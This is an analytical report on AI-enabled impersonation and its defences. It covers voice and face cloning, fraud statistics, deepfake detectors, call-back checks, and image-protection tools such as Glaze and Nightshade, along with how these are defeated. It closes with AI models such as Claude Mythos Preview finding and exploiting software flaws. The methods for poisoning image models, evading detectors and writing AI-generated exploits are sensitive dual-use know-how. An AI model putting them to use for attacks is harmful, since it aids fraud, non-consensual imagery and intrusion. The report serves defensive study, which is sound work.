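The sample needed to clone a voice has hardly shrunk since 2019, because it was already very short. Google researchers cloned voices from a few seconds of speech in 2018, and Microsoft's VALL-E did it from three seconds in 2023. Microsoft trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of speech, about a hundredth of what Zyphra used.

Cloning a face now takes a single picture. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made videos of people speaking from only the first frame of a real video, using three models that anyone can download. The models generate the movements, so the person's own mannerisms may be missing, but the face is right. Some people alter their photographs before posting them to prevent this kind of use.

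Cloned voices have improved more in quality than in the length of sample they require. Clark and colleagues measured the similarity of voices with a speaker-verification network, the kind of software that some banks use to recognise customers by voice. On clean recordings, their clones scored 83.4 for similarity to the speaker, while genuine second recordings of the same people scored 70.7. The final round of training rewarded the model for scoring well on this same network, but the version before that round already scored 83.1. On recordings made in everyday conditions, the clones scored 77.3, slightly below the 79.3 for genuine recordings. A bank that accepts a voice as proof of identity can therefore expect good clones to pass. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another new voice model, lists impersonation and attempts to fool speaker verification among the risks of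 releasing that model.

The Zyphra model also runs on a Pixel 9 phone, where it generates speech as fast as a person talks and starts within 0.8 seconds. In a four-language comparison, its clones sounded about as similar to the speaker as those of leading paid services, although it got more words wrong when the sample was noisy. A fraudster therefore no longer needs an account with a company that might notice the abuse.

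Video still takes more computing power. The three open models in DF26 took about 33, 12 and 3 minutes to make a clip, which the researchers cut to five seconds, on one H200, an expensive data-centre chip rentable by the hour. This delay is a bigger obstacle to faking a live video call than to preparing a clip in advance, and a prepared clip is enough for a fake advertisement.

### What fraud records show

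In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25 million) in 15 transfers. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee had received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer, and at first suspected a trick. A video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues then convinced the employee, but all of them were fakes. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

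The Arup case shows that the method can work, but it is little evidence of how often it does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that scams using AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and harmful they are remain limited.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first to include a category for AI. It lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million.

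| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

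Business email compromise means tricking a company into paying, often by posing as an executive or a supplier. The AI category includes chatbots that hold thousands of conversations at once, invented profiles, and videos in which a celebrity seems to recommend an investment. Most of it does not involve clones of people the victim knows. The closest figure for cloned relatives is the just over $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a family member in trouble.

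The count depends on whether victims recognised AI. The FBI thinks many people who lost money to investment scams did not realise that AI was involved, which would make the figures too low. Some victims may also blame AI for an ordinary impostor. The bureau did not record AI in earlier years, so it is too early to identify a trend. Total losses rose by 26 per cent in 2025, but that figure covers all fraud. Keith Custer, an FBI agent interviewed in WMAR's *You’re on a hit list*, said that some of the increase over the past three years may come from more people reporting.

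Britain has a longer data series, though it does not count AI-enabled fraud separately. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster deceives the victim into making the transfer.

| Losses in £ million | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | 137.3 | 78.9 | 55.5 |
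| Other impersonation | 77.5 | 57.3 | 36.9 |
| Impersonation of a chief executive | 12.7 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Investment scams | 171.7 | 107.8 | 221.5 |
| Romance scams | 30.9 | 36.5 | 39.2 |
| All authorised push payment fraud | 583.2 | 459.7 | 576.4 |

Losses to the three kinds of impersonation fell by 57 per cent in four years, while cloning tools improved and became easier to get. In the United States, by contrast, reported losses to government impersonators among people over 60 rose from $180 million in 2023 to $413 million in 2025. The two countries count different things, so the size of the gap means little, but the opposite trends are notable.

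UK Finance, which represents the banks and has an interest in crediting them, attributes the fall in police and bank impersonation to public campaigns and to the warnings banks show customers during a payment. The fall began in 2022, so it cannot be due to the rule that has required banks to reimburse most victims since October 2024. Fraudsters may also have moved to easier scams, as the growth in investment fraud suggests. They have not given up, since BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, recorded 62 per cent more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025.

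None of this shows how much AI added to any type of scam. Without cloning, British impersonation losses might have fallen further. But the wide availability of cloning tools was not enough to make those losses rise.

### Automatic detectors

Detectors are the defence that most resembles the attack. A developer trains a model on real and fake recordings to tell them apart by the traces that generators leave behind. This is difficult because each generator leaves different traces.

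Shykula and colleagues tested how serious this problem is. They collected 271 real five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, at an official event or in a studio. For each clip, they used an AI model to describe the scene and video generators to produce matching fakes. This gave them 2,420 fakes from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Because the scenes match, a detector can't succeed by relying on differences in setting, such as the tidier backgrounds that fakes tend to have.

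They then tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with manipulated faces. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The best detector on CelebDF++, another collection of mostly face swaps and animated faces, scored 94.3 per cent there and 49.8 per cent on the new fakes. GenD-PE did best on the new fakes, with 69.7 per cent, down from 89.9 per cent on CelebDF++.

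Individual results vary even more than the averages. One detector scored 92.9 on videos from one version of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 and 26.7 on videos from Google's Veo 3.1. A score far below 50 means that the detector usually rated the fakes as more likely to be real than the real videos.

Detectors of cloned speech have the same problem. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected fakes that circulated in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio, from 88 websites in 52 languages. The best open-source detectors scored lower on this collection than on older tests, by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The same paper cites a test in which lowering the quality of the files defeated most open-source detectors.

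This is partly because detectors often learn shortcuts. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress to detectors learning the features of a particular test set and little about how forgeries differ from real recordings. For instance, if all the fakes in a collection have the same compression, a detector can score well by recognising the compression.

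Even a much better detector would be hard to use where fakes are rare. Suppose one call in 10,000 to a bank uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95 per cent of cloned voices but wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine callers. Only about one in 530 flagged calls would use a cloned voice. The bank could ask flagged callers for another proof of identity, but could not refuse them on the basis of the flag alone.

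### Whether data efficiency helps detectors

Developers of detectors need examples from new generators, and data efficiency reduces how many they need. Shykula and colleagues used the design of GenD-PE but started from a general image model instead of the old face-swap training. They trained the new detector on official-statement clips from one open generator, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5. The set had only 71 fakes, which one chip could produce in about 14 hours. They tested the detector on the other two kinds of scene.

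The mean score across all generators rose from 76.0 to 82.3. On fakes from xAI's Grok Imagine, which the detector had not been trained on, the score rose from 66.5 to 96.8, and on Veo 3.1 it rose from 76.6 to 95.6. Adapting a general model with a little data therefore lets a defender update a detector with a few dozen clips, just as it lets an attacker clone a face from one picture.

But the gain was uneven. The score on one version of Lightricks' LTX 2.3 fell from 86.5 to 67.0. The lowest score matters more than the mean because an attacker can choose the generator that the detector handles worst, and it rose only from 65.2 to 65.8. The gain also depended on the training data. Training on clips from Wan 2.2 left the mean almost unchanged, and training on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it.

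Defenders could keep retraining a detector on every new generator, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* proposes. Each update would still lag behind the generator, because defenders need time to obtain examples, retrain the detector and distribute the new version. They can also face legal obstacles. Shykula's team bought access to four commercial generators through a platform that forbids using the generators' clips to train any model, including a detector. The clips that defenders may freely train on come from open models, which attackers can also use to practise against any public detector.

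### Viewers and listeners

The same researchers had an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, label 30 muted clips per session as real or fake. The volunteers recognised 52.6 per cent of the new fakes, compared with 74.5 per cent of those in CelebDF++. The researchers call 52.6 per cent barely above chance. That is a little too pessimistic, because the volunteers called only 24 per cent of real clips fake, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

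Viewers could not tell the best fakes from genuine clips. When LTX 2.3 started from the first frame of a real video, viewers called the result fake 25.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as they did with genuine clips. LTX 2.3 was also the fastest of the three open generators.

Automatic detectors did fairly well on the same LTX clips, with three scoring between 79 and 84. The reverse was true of Grok Imagine, where people spotted 76.5 per cent of the fakes and most detectors did worse than guessing. People and detectors evidently respond to different traces, so using both should catch more fakes than either alone.

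A silent five-second test is artificial. On a real call, the victim can hear the caller and has time to ask questions, but also feels urgency and usually isn't looking for a fake. Sound may not help much, since Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported in 2025 that listeners judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated about 60 per cent of the time.

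### Provenance marking

Provenance marking records where a file came from, so people don't have to judge it by how it looks or sounds. One method is for a camera or editing program to attach a cryptographically signed record of how it made the file, which lets software detect later changes. The main standard for these records is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI support. Another method is a watermark, a faint pattern that a generator such as Google's adds to the image or sound itself and that matching software can detect.

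Better clones don't weaken either method, but both need cooperation. A signed record disappears when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a site that strips it. A watermark survives more handling, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the step that adds it. A missing mark therefore proves nothing, at least until most genuine recordings carry one.

Marking is most useful to people who want others to believe them. A government can sign its official videos, and a newspaper can check the signature before it reports on them. Marking does little for a grandparent on the telephone, because an ordinary call carries no signed record of who is speaking.

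### Confirmation through a second channel

WRTV's *'Under attack'*, a local television report from Indianapolis, advises hanging up and calling the person or agency back on a number you already know. It also suggests that families agree on a secret word for emergencies. Companies can similarly require a call to a number on file before anyone pays a new account.

Calling back works however good the clone is, because a clone makes an incoming call more convincing but doesn't connect the fraudster to the real person's telephone. When the victim calls back, the real grandchild answers and knows nothing about an accident. Calling back only works if the victim dials the number themselves, because fraudsters can fake the number on the screen. A secret word also helps, because fraudsters can't get it from recordings of a person's voice if the person has never said it in public.

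A simple formula, offered here as an illustration, separates the quality of the clone from the check. Let q be the probability that the clone convinces the victim, v the probability that the victim checks, and h the probability that the fraudster also controls the second channel. The fraud then succeeds with probability

q · (1 − v · (1 − h)).

If nobody checks, improving the clone from q = 0.5 to a perfect 1 raises the success rate from 50 to 100 per cent. If 90 per cent of people check and h is 0.01, the same improvement raises it from about 5 to 11 per cent. If everyone checks, a perfect clone succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Fraudsters sometimes take over a telephone number (a SIM swap), but the FBI received only 971 complaints about this in 2025.

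The formula treats v as independent of q, which is true only if people check every time. If they check only when something seems wrong, a better clone also makes them less likely to check. The call ended the Arup employee's suspicion of the message. By contrast, Thomas Hutchings, a landlord in Fort Wayne, told WRTV that he telephoned the county about a $4,900 invoice because the sender's email address looked wrong. A more careful fraudster would have removed that clue. A rule that requires a check on every payment above a certain sum doesn't depend on anyone noticing a clue.

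Calling back takes time but no training data, so data efficiency doesn't affect how well it works. Tucker and colleagues expected defences to improve along with attacks as data efficiency rose. That is true of detectors for cloned voices and faces, but calling back is more dependable, and people could have adopted the habit before deepfakes existed.

Calling back on a known number protects only against impersonation of someone the victim can reach. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* mentions fake videos from 2026 in which the Governor of the Bank of Italy promotes an investment. Viewers have no number for the governor, and many would not think of calling. Investment scams account for 71 per cent of the losses in the FBI's AI category, so calling back does not prevent most of the recorded losses. In these cases, a victim can check the firm that asks for the money.

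### Who has adopted which defence

British banks have adopted the most defensive measures, partly because they bear much of the cost of fraud. They are the only industry that must reimburse victims, who got back 88 per cent of the losses covered by the rule in its first year. Thirty-eight major banks and building societies have joined the industry's public awareness campaign. Branch staff can call the police when a customer seems to be acting under a fraudster's influence, which UK Finance says prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025. Some banks also receive live warning signals from mobile networks, and the industry has begun using a list of registered investment firms to address scams that calling back does not catch.

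Commercial video generators restrict some uses. Shykula's team made its clips of official statements only with open models because of the commercial platform's rules, and the commercial providers rejected six other requests.

Adoption is weakest on the online platforms and phone networks where most scams begin. According to UK Finance, 66 per cent of authorised push payment cases in 2025 started online and another 17 per cent started by telephone or text message. Measures by technology and telecoms companies are largely voluntary. UK Finance describes the results as inconsistent, though its members would benefit if those companies shared the cost. In one trial, a large platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent advertisements when it used intelligence from banks.

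## Altering photographs so that models cannot learn from them

Detectors and call-backs come into play once a fake exists. Another defence works earlier, by altering the pictures an attacker needs for training. Before posting a photograph, its owner changes the pixels slightly. The photograph looks the same to people, but a model that trains on it learns something false. In the 2020 model, this means the attacker still has d examples, but they no longer give the performance f(d).

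### Adapting an image model to one person or style

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. The trained model can then use a caption to gradually turn pure noise into a new picture. It can draw dogs in general, but no description is detailed enough to make it draw one particular dog.

Two methods published in August 2022 taught image models to draw a particular subject from a handful of pictures. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced *textual inversion*, which leaves the model unchanged and searches for a new "word", a set of numbers that can replace a real word in the prompt and make the model draw the subject. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes the model itself. To teach it a particular dog, the user captions three to five pictures of the dog "a [V]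 dog", where [V] is a rare string that the model associates with almost nothing, and continues training until the string stands for that dog. Including the word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs in general, such as what they look like from behind.

With so few pictures, the model may start to draw every dog as that dog. Ruiz and colleagues prevented this by having the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs and training on those as well. The quantity to minimise is

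error on the subject's pictures + λ · error on the ordinary pictures,

where λ sets the weight of the second term (they used 1). Training took about five minutes on one data-centre chip. An earlier method for faces had needed around 100 pictures.

A third technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, reduced the computation enough for home computers. The user trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found online guides that promised a working result from 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Copying an artist's style takes about as much data and computation. As with cloned voices, whoever trained the general model has supplied nearly all the data.

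### How widely people share adapted models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted adapted models on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models. By the end of 2024, the site offered 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", a label that almost always meant photorealistic pictures of a real, named person. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the open-weight model Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

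Some of the targets were not well known. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a general repository of AI models, and found that 96 per cent depicted women. They found no mention of consent in any description on Hugging Face.

The main harm is intimate images made without the person's consent. The study didn't generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so its evidence of what the models are for comes from their labels. About 15 per cent of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy". Openly sexual tags were much rarer (77 models had the tag "nude"), but Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. One description mentioned that the model had been trained on explicit pictures.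 The count also excludes models that people keep to themselves or share privately, and one downloaded model can make any number of images. In surveys that Hawkins and colleagues cite, 15 per cent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13 per cent of British teenagers had some experience of one.

Artists face a different harm. An illustrator can lose commissions to a model that copies their style, and the imitations crowd the illustrator's own work out of search results.

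### How protective alteration works

An image model compares pictures using lists of numbers rather than pixel by pixel. A part of the model called the feature extractor, written Φ, turns each picture into a list, and pictures that the model treats as similar get similar lists. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture's pixels can change its list a lot.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, used this against face recognition. Companies such as Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs from the web and trained models that could name a stranger in the street. Fawkes takes a user's photograph x and a photograph x_T of somebody who looks quite different, and searches for a change δ that minimises

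distance(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), with |δ| < ρ,

where ρ is a limit on how visible the change may be. A company that trains on the altered photographs learns to associate the user's name with the wrong region of the feature space. When a street camera then takes an ordinary photograph of the user, its features land somewhere else, and the model picks another name. Shan and colleagues reported protection above 95 per cent however the company trained its model, and 100 per cent against the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. With half of the user's training pictures unaltered, they still reached over 80 per cent, with help from an extra, fictitious identity.

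The same University of Chicago laboratory applied the idea to art. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) moved a picture's features towards another artistic style, so that a model adapted to a charcoal realist's work might produce something closer to abstract painting. More than 1,000 artists judged the results and rated the protection successful in 93 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent for unprotected art. The success rate was 87 per cent when only a quarter of an artist's online work had been altered. Of the artists surveyed, 92 per cent would have been willing to post the altered work.

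Nightshade, from the same group as Glaze, is meant to damage the general model for everyone, rather than one person's adapted copy, and so deter companies from collecting art without permission. A small number of altered pictures can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions, because few of those pictures concern any one thing. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, found that over 92 per cent of the concepts in a set of 600 million pictures each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent of them. Natural pictures of a concept also differ so much that their influences partly cancel out, whereas the altered ones all push the model in the same direction. Fifty altered pictures were usually enough to make a leading open model draw a cow when asked for a car. About 250 such attacks on different words left the model unable to draw anything sensible.

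### The timing objection

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this kind of defence fails because the user has to act first. Once the user has posted an altered photograph, they can't change copies that other people have saved, but anyone with a copy can choose a training method later. The alteration therefore has to defeat every future model for as long as the user's face stays recognisable, and a model trained on pictures of a 20-year-old can still recognise the same person at 30.

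They describe two ways a company can exploit this. It can wait for better models and apply them to its old photographs. If it doesn't want to wait, it can run the public protection tool on photographs of other people and train its model to treat the altered and unaltered versions as the same face.

To test both, they used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people, they altered all the pictures a company might have collected, then had the model name the person in new, unaltered ones. A standard model got protected people wrong about 55 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people. After the extra training, it recognised protected people as accurately as it did everyone else.

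People training face recognisers could also overcome the alterations by waiting for newer models. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one model, the one its developers had designed it against. The 2021 update defeated several established models but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month before the update. A similar tool, LowKey, defeated MagFace but failed against a face recogniser built on CLIP, an OpenAI model published in the same month as LowKey. Users of the first Fawkes couldn't protect themselves by switching to the update. When half of a person's pictures carried the old alteration and half the new, a model that the update normally fooled every time was wrong in only 6 per cent of cases.

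Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race between people who alter their photographs and those who train models on them, because a better defence cannot make up for an earlier failure. A single model that overcomes the alterations exposes all the pictures already collected, and its owner can ignore any that users post later with stronger protection. Most people also have unaltered pictures online from before the tools for altering them existed.

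The Glaze team replied that protecting art differs from protecting faces. A face recogniser gives a single name, so weakening the alteration slightly can fully restore the correct answer. A generated imitation of an artist's work can still be partly wrong, and then it is no use to a forger. In the team's own test of the extra-training method, artists still rated the protection successful in over 88 per cent of cases.

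### Later tests and the developers' reply

That advantage did not hold up in independent tests. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, applied Glaze and two similar tools to the work of ten artists, then tried to get round the protection, mostly with ordinary image software that was older than the tools. They showed people an imitation made from protected art next to one made from unprotected art. People would prefer the first about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With the best method against each tool, the median preference for the imitation made from protected art was above 40 per cent. For Glaze, the figure was about 30 per cent even when the researchers made no attempt to get round it and only used a different training program from the one in the Glaze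 paper.

The two groups also disagree about who should judge. Shan and colleagues relied on artists, who notice flaws. Hönig's team used paid online workers, partly because most of the artists it approached were reluctant to take part. It also pointed out that most people who buy illustrations are not artists.

The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reports that researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio also found Glaze and Nightshade inadequate, using a method that detects altered pictures and restores them. By then people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes how publicly available, general-purpose image models defeated six protection schemes. Nobody had to build a special tool,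 because progress in ordinary image editing had weakened the defence as a side effect.

Defenses have also improved. The method in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) alters a picture in about one second, at least four times faster than its rivals, and gave the best protection of the methods compared even after an attacker had lightly cleaned the pictures. *Location Matters* (2026) reports face protection that also worked against two image models and two adaptation methods it was not designed for. Those models were already years old, however, so the result is weak evidence about future models. *PREEMPT* (2026), a common test for such methods, found that their ranking changed when someone edited a picture several times in a row, so a method's score after one edit may not predict how well it protects after several.

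The developers of Glaze acknowledge in their paper that a future method may expose art that artists have already protected, and the Glaze website calls the tool a first step while the law catches up. In a reply to Hönig's team on the same website, they dispute that imperfect protection is worse than none. They argue that anti-virus programs and spam filters are useful even though attackers keep finding ways past them, and that artists are willing to update their tools and treat their pictures again. They add that removing the alteration often damages the picture, especially faces and textured work. Hönig had told them of the results in advance, and they released a version that resisted the attack better.

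### When a fixed defence still helps

The comparison with spam filters holds only in part, because an update to Glaze protects new pictures but not copies that people have already saved, whereas an updated filter continues to protect the same inbox.

How much this matters depends on how long the pictures stay useful to an attacker. As a rough illustration, suppose that the misuse a picture would attract fades exponentially, with an average lifetime τ, and that the alteration works for a time T. The share of misuse it can prevent is at most

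1 − e^(−T/τ).

If the alteration works for one year and the picture stays useful for ten years on average, as one of a face might, the protected share is about 10 per cent. If the picture stays useful for one year on average, the share is 63 per cent. Some artists' work is closer to the second case. In the Glaze survey, more than 81 per cent of artists said that their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about the theft of old work. Over 40 per cent of those with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total within a year. Both shares assume that the alteration works for some time after posting, but it gives no protection against an attacker who already has a method that defeats it.

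The defence therefore helps mainly against people who make no effort to get round it, and only partly even then, judging by the 30 per cent in Hönig's test. That group may also shrink quickly, because once one developer builds a cleaning step into a popular program, every user has it without needing to know what it does. The access effect applies to getting round a defence as much as to the attack itself.

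Data efficiency also weakens the defence by letting attackers work from the few photographs left unaltered. Someone with 200 photographs online who alters 95 per cent of them leaves 10 unaltered. That is fewer than the 20 to 30 recommended in LoRA guides, but more than enough for DreamBooth, and talking-head generators need only one. An attacker who can tell which pictures are altered can leave them out, and Radiya-Dixit's team detected pictures altered by Fawkes and LowKey with 99.8 per cent accuracy. The fewer pictures a model needs, the closer to complete the protection has to be, but people cannot control the pictures that their friends, schools and employers post.

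Weak protection can be worse than none, depending on what the owner would otherwise do. An illustrator who has to show work online to get commissions loses little by altering it. A person who would have kept their photographs private, but posts them because they believe altering them makes this safe, ends up worse off.

Nightshade doesn't have to stay effective for as long as the other tools. It succeeds if a company trains on the altered pictures and has to pay to repair the model, even if the company later learns to filter such pictures out. This depends on companies not checking pictures before training, and the 2025 method makes checking easier.

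### Removal duties, bans and hosting rules

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues called for legislation, which has a timing advantage over altering photographs. A law passed this year covers an image that someone publishes next year from a photograph posted ten years ago, whether or not the owner altered the photograph.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic ones made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a minor, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect*. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) puts the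 fine at up to $53,088 per violation.

National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the duty, advises platforms to keep a digital fingerprint of each removed image and share it through services such as StopNCII.org. Other platforms can then block the same image. But someone with an adapted model can make a new image with a new fingerprint in seconds, and the victim has to find it and request removal again. The duty also begins only after publication, so it does not cover images that circulate privately.

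Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, which undress a person in an existing photograph. Providers must build in adequate safeguards before they sell a system in the EU, and the ban also covers those who use one for this purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

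One reason for the ban was a surge of sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*. A ban can be enforced against a source like this because one company can change the product for all its users, but a person who runs an adapted open-weight model at home is much harder to find.

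Courts can also strike down such bans. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for the tools or the company, but thinks the law is so broad that it violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

It is too early to see an effect on the number of victims. The EU ban is days old, and the clearest sign of American enforcement is the warning letters the commission sent to a dozen websites in May, as Newsroom America reported.

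There is somewhat more evidence on the rules of sites that host models. In December 2024, Hugging Face prohibited content that depicts people without their explicit consent. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people but allowed models of them, so an uploader only had to keep the sample pictures decent. Hawkins and colleagues counted how many of the more popular variants of two model families targeted a real person:

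| Model family | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The stricter site had far fewer models, but the comparison makes it look better than it should. The sites attract different users, and on Civitai the researchers looked only at LoRA models, the type most often used for this purpose. Hugging Face also enforced its rule inconsistently, as the 186 Flux models show.

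Civitai's record on children is better evidence that enforcement works. The site prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and removed five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site meant to produce photorealistic minors. Enforcing a consent rule for adults also looks feasible, because a small group does much of the uploading. All the celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, and one account had posted 975 of them. Deleting a model stops new downloads from the site but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

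## Finding and fixing flaws in software

Software makers can repair copies already in use, which artists who alter their pictures cannot do. Tucker and colleagues identified automated flaw-finding as a tool for both attackers and defenders. In 2026, AI models became good enough at finding flaws to test whether defenders can keep up.

### How a model finds and repairs a flaw

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets somebody make it do something its owner never intended, such as crash, reveal data or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw. Until recently, most automatic searches for flaws relied on fuzzers, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A language model can also find flaws without a crash, by reading the source code and looking for assumptions that might fail.

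*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic use the model to search for flaws in software. They put a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only lists constants gets a 1, and one that handles data from the internet may get a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, so that they don't all report the same flaw.

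Each copy reads the code, guesses what could go wrong and runs the program to check, repeating this as often as necessary. It then either states that it found nothing or reports a flaw along with an input that triggers it. A final copy reviews the reports and filters out flaws that are real but trivial.

A flaw in FFmpeg, a free video program that most large video services rely on, shows the value of reading code. FFmpeg's decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In the table, 65,535 means "no slice". Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, but someone could build a frame with so many that one was numbered 65,535. The decoder would then mistake an empty position for part of that slice and write outside its own memory.

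This flaw in FFmpeg dated from 2010. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Random inputs almost never contain a frame this unusual, but the clash between the two meanings is visible in the code. FFmpeg's developers have since fixed the flaw, and Carlini's team thinks it would have been hard to exploit.

Memory errors like this one are the easiest flaws to confirm. A standard tool stops the program whenever it accesses memory it shouldn't, so false alarms are rare. All 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported to the makers of the Firefox browser were real. Other flaws are harder to judge because somebody has to know what the designers intended, such as whether they meant to let a user read a certain file.

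To repair a flaw, a developer or a model changes the code, reruns the input that triggered the flaw to check that it no longer does, and runs the program's other tests to check that nothing else has broken. Models can draft the repair, but the maintainer, the person responsible for the project, still has to decide whether it suits the rest of the program and then release it.

### The data each side holds

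Attackers and defenders have the same source code for open-source software. The maker of a closed program has the source, while attackers have only the version that computers run, which is much harder to read. Models are reducing this advantage, since Mythos Preview also found flaws in closed programs by reconstructing how they work.

Both sides can also study past flaws. Public catalogues give each known flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and open-source projects keep every past repair public. Software makers have private records too, such as crash reports from customers and notes on flaws they fixed without announcing them.

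Network logs, which record connections and logins, belong almost entirely to defenders. A security company that watches thousands of networks can train an intrusion detector on their logs. A small firm may have recorded only a few attacks, so it gains more from better data efficiency.

Finding flaws now takes hardly any specialised data. Mythos Preview's ability to find them came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from Anthropic training it for this task. An attacker therefore needs only access to a capable model and the money to run it, not a collection of past flaws. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let anyone crash a machine remotely.

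### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release. Earlier models could already find flaws. Opus 4.6 had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). But these earlier models were poor at writing exploits, which gave defenders some protection.

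Mythos Preview removed much of that protection. When Carlini's team asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, it gained full control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 had not done once. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit in the morning, a direct example of the access effect.

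Some outside evidence supports these results. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as tests. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one release of Firefox.

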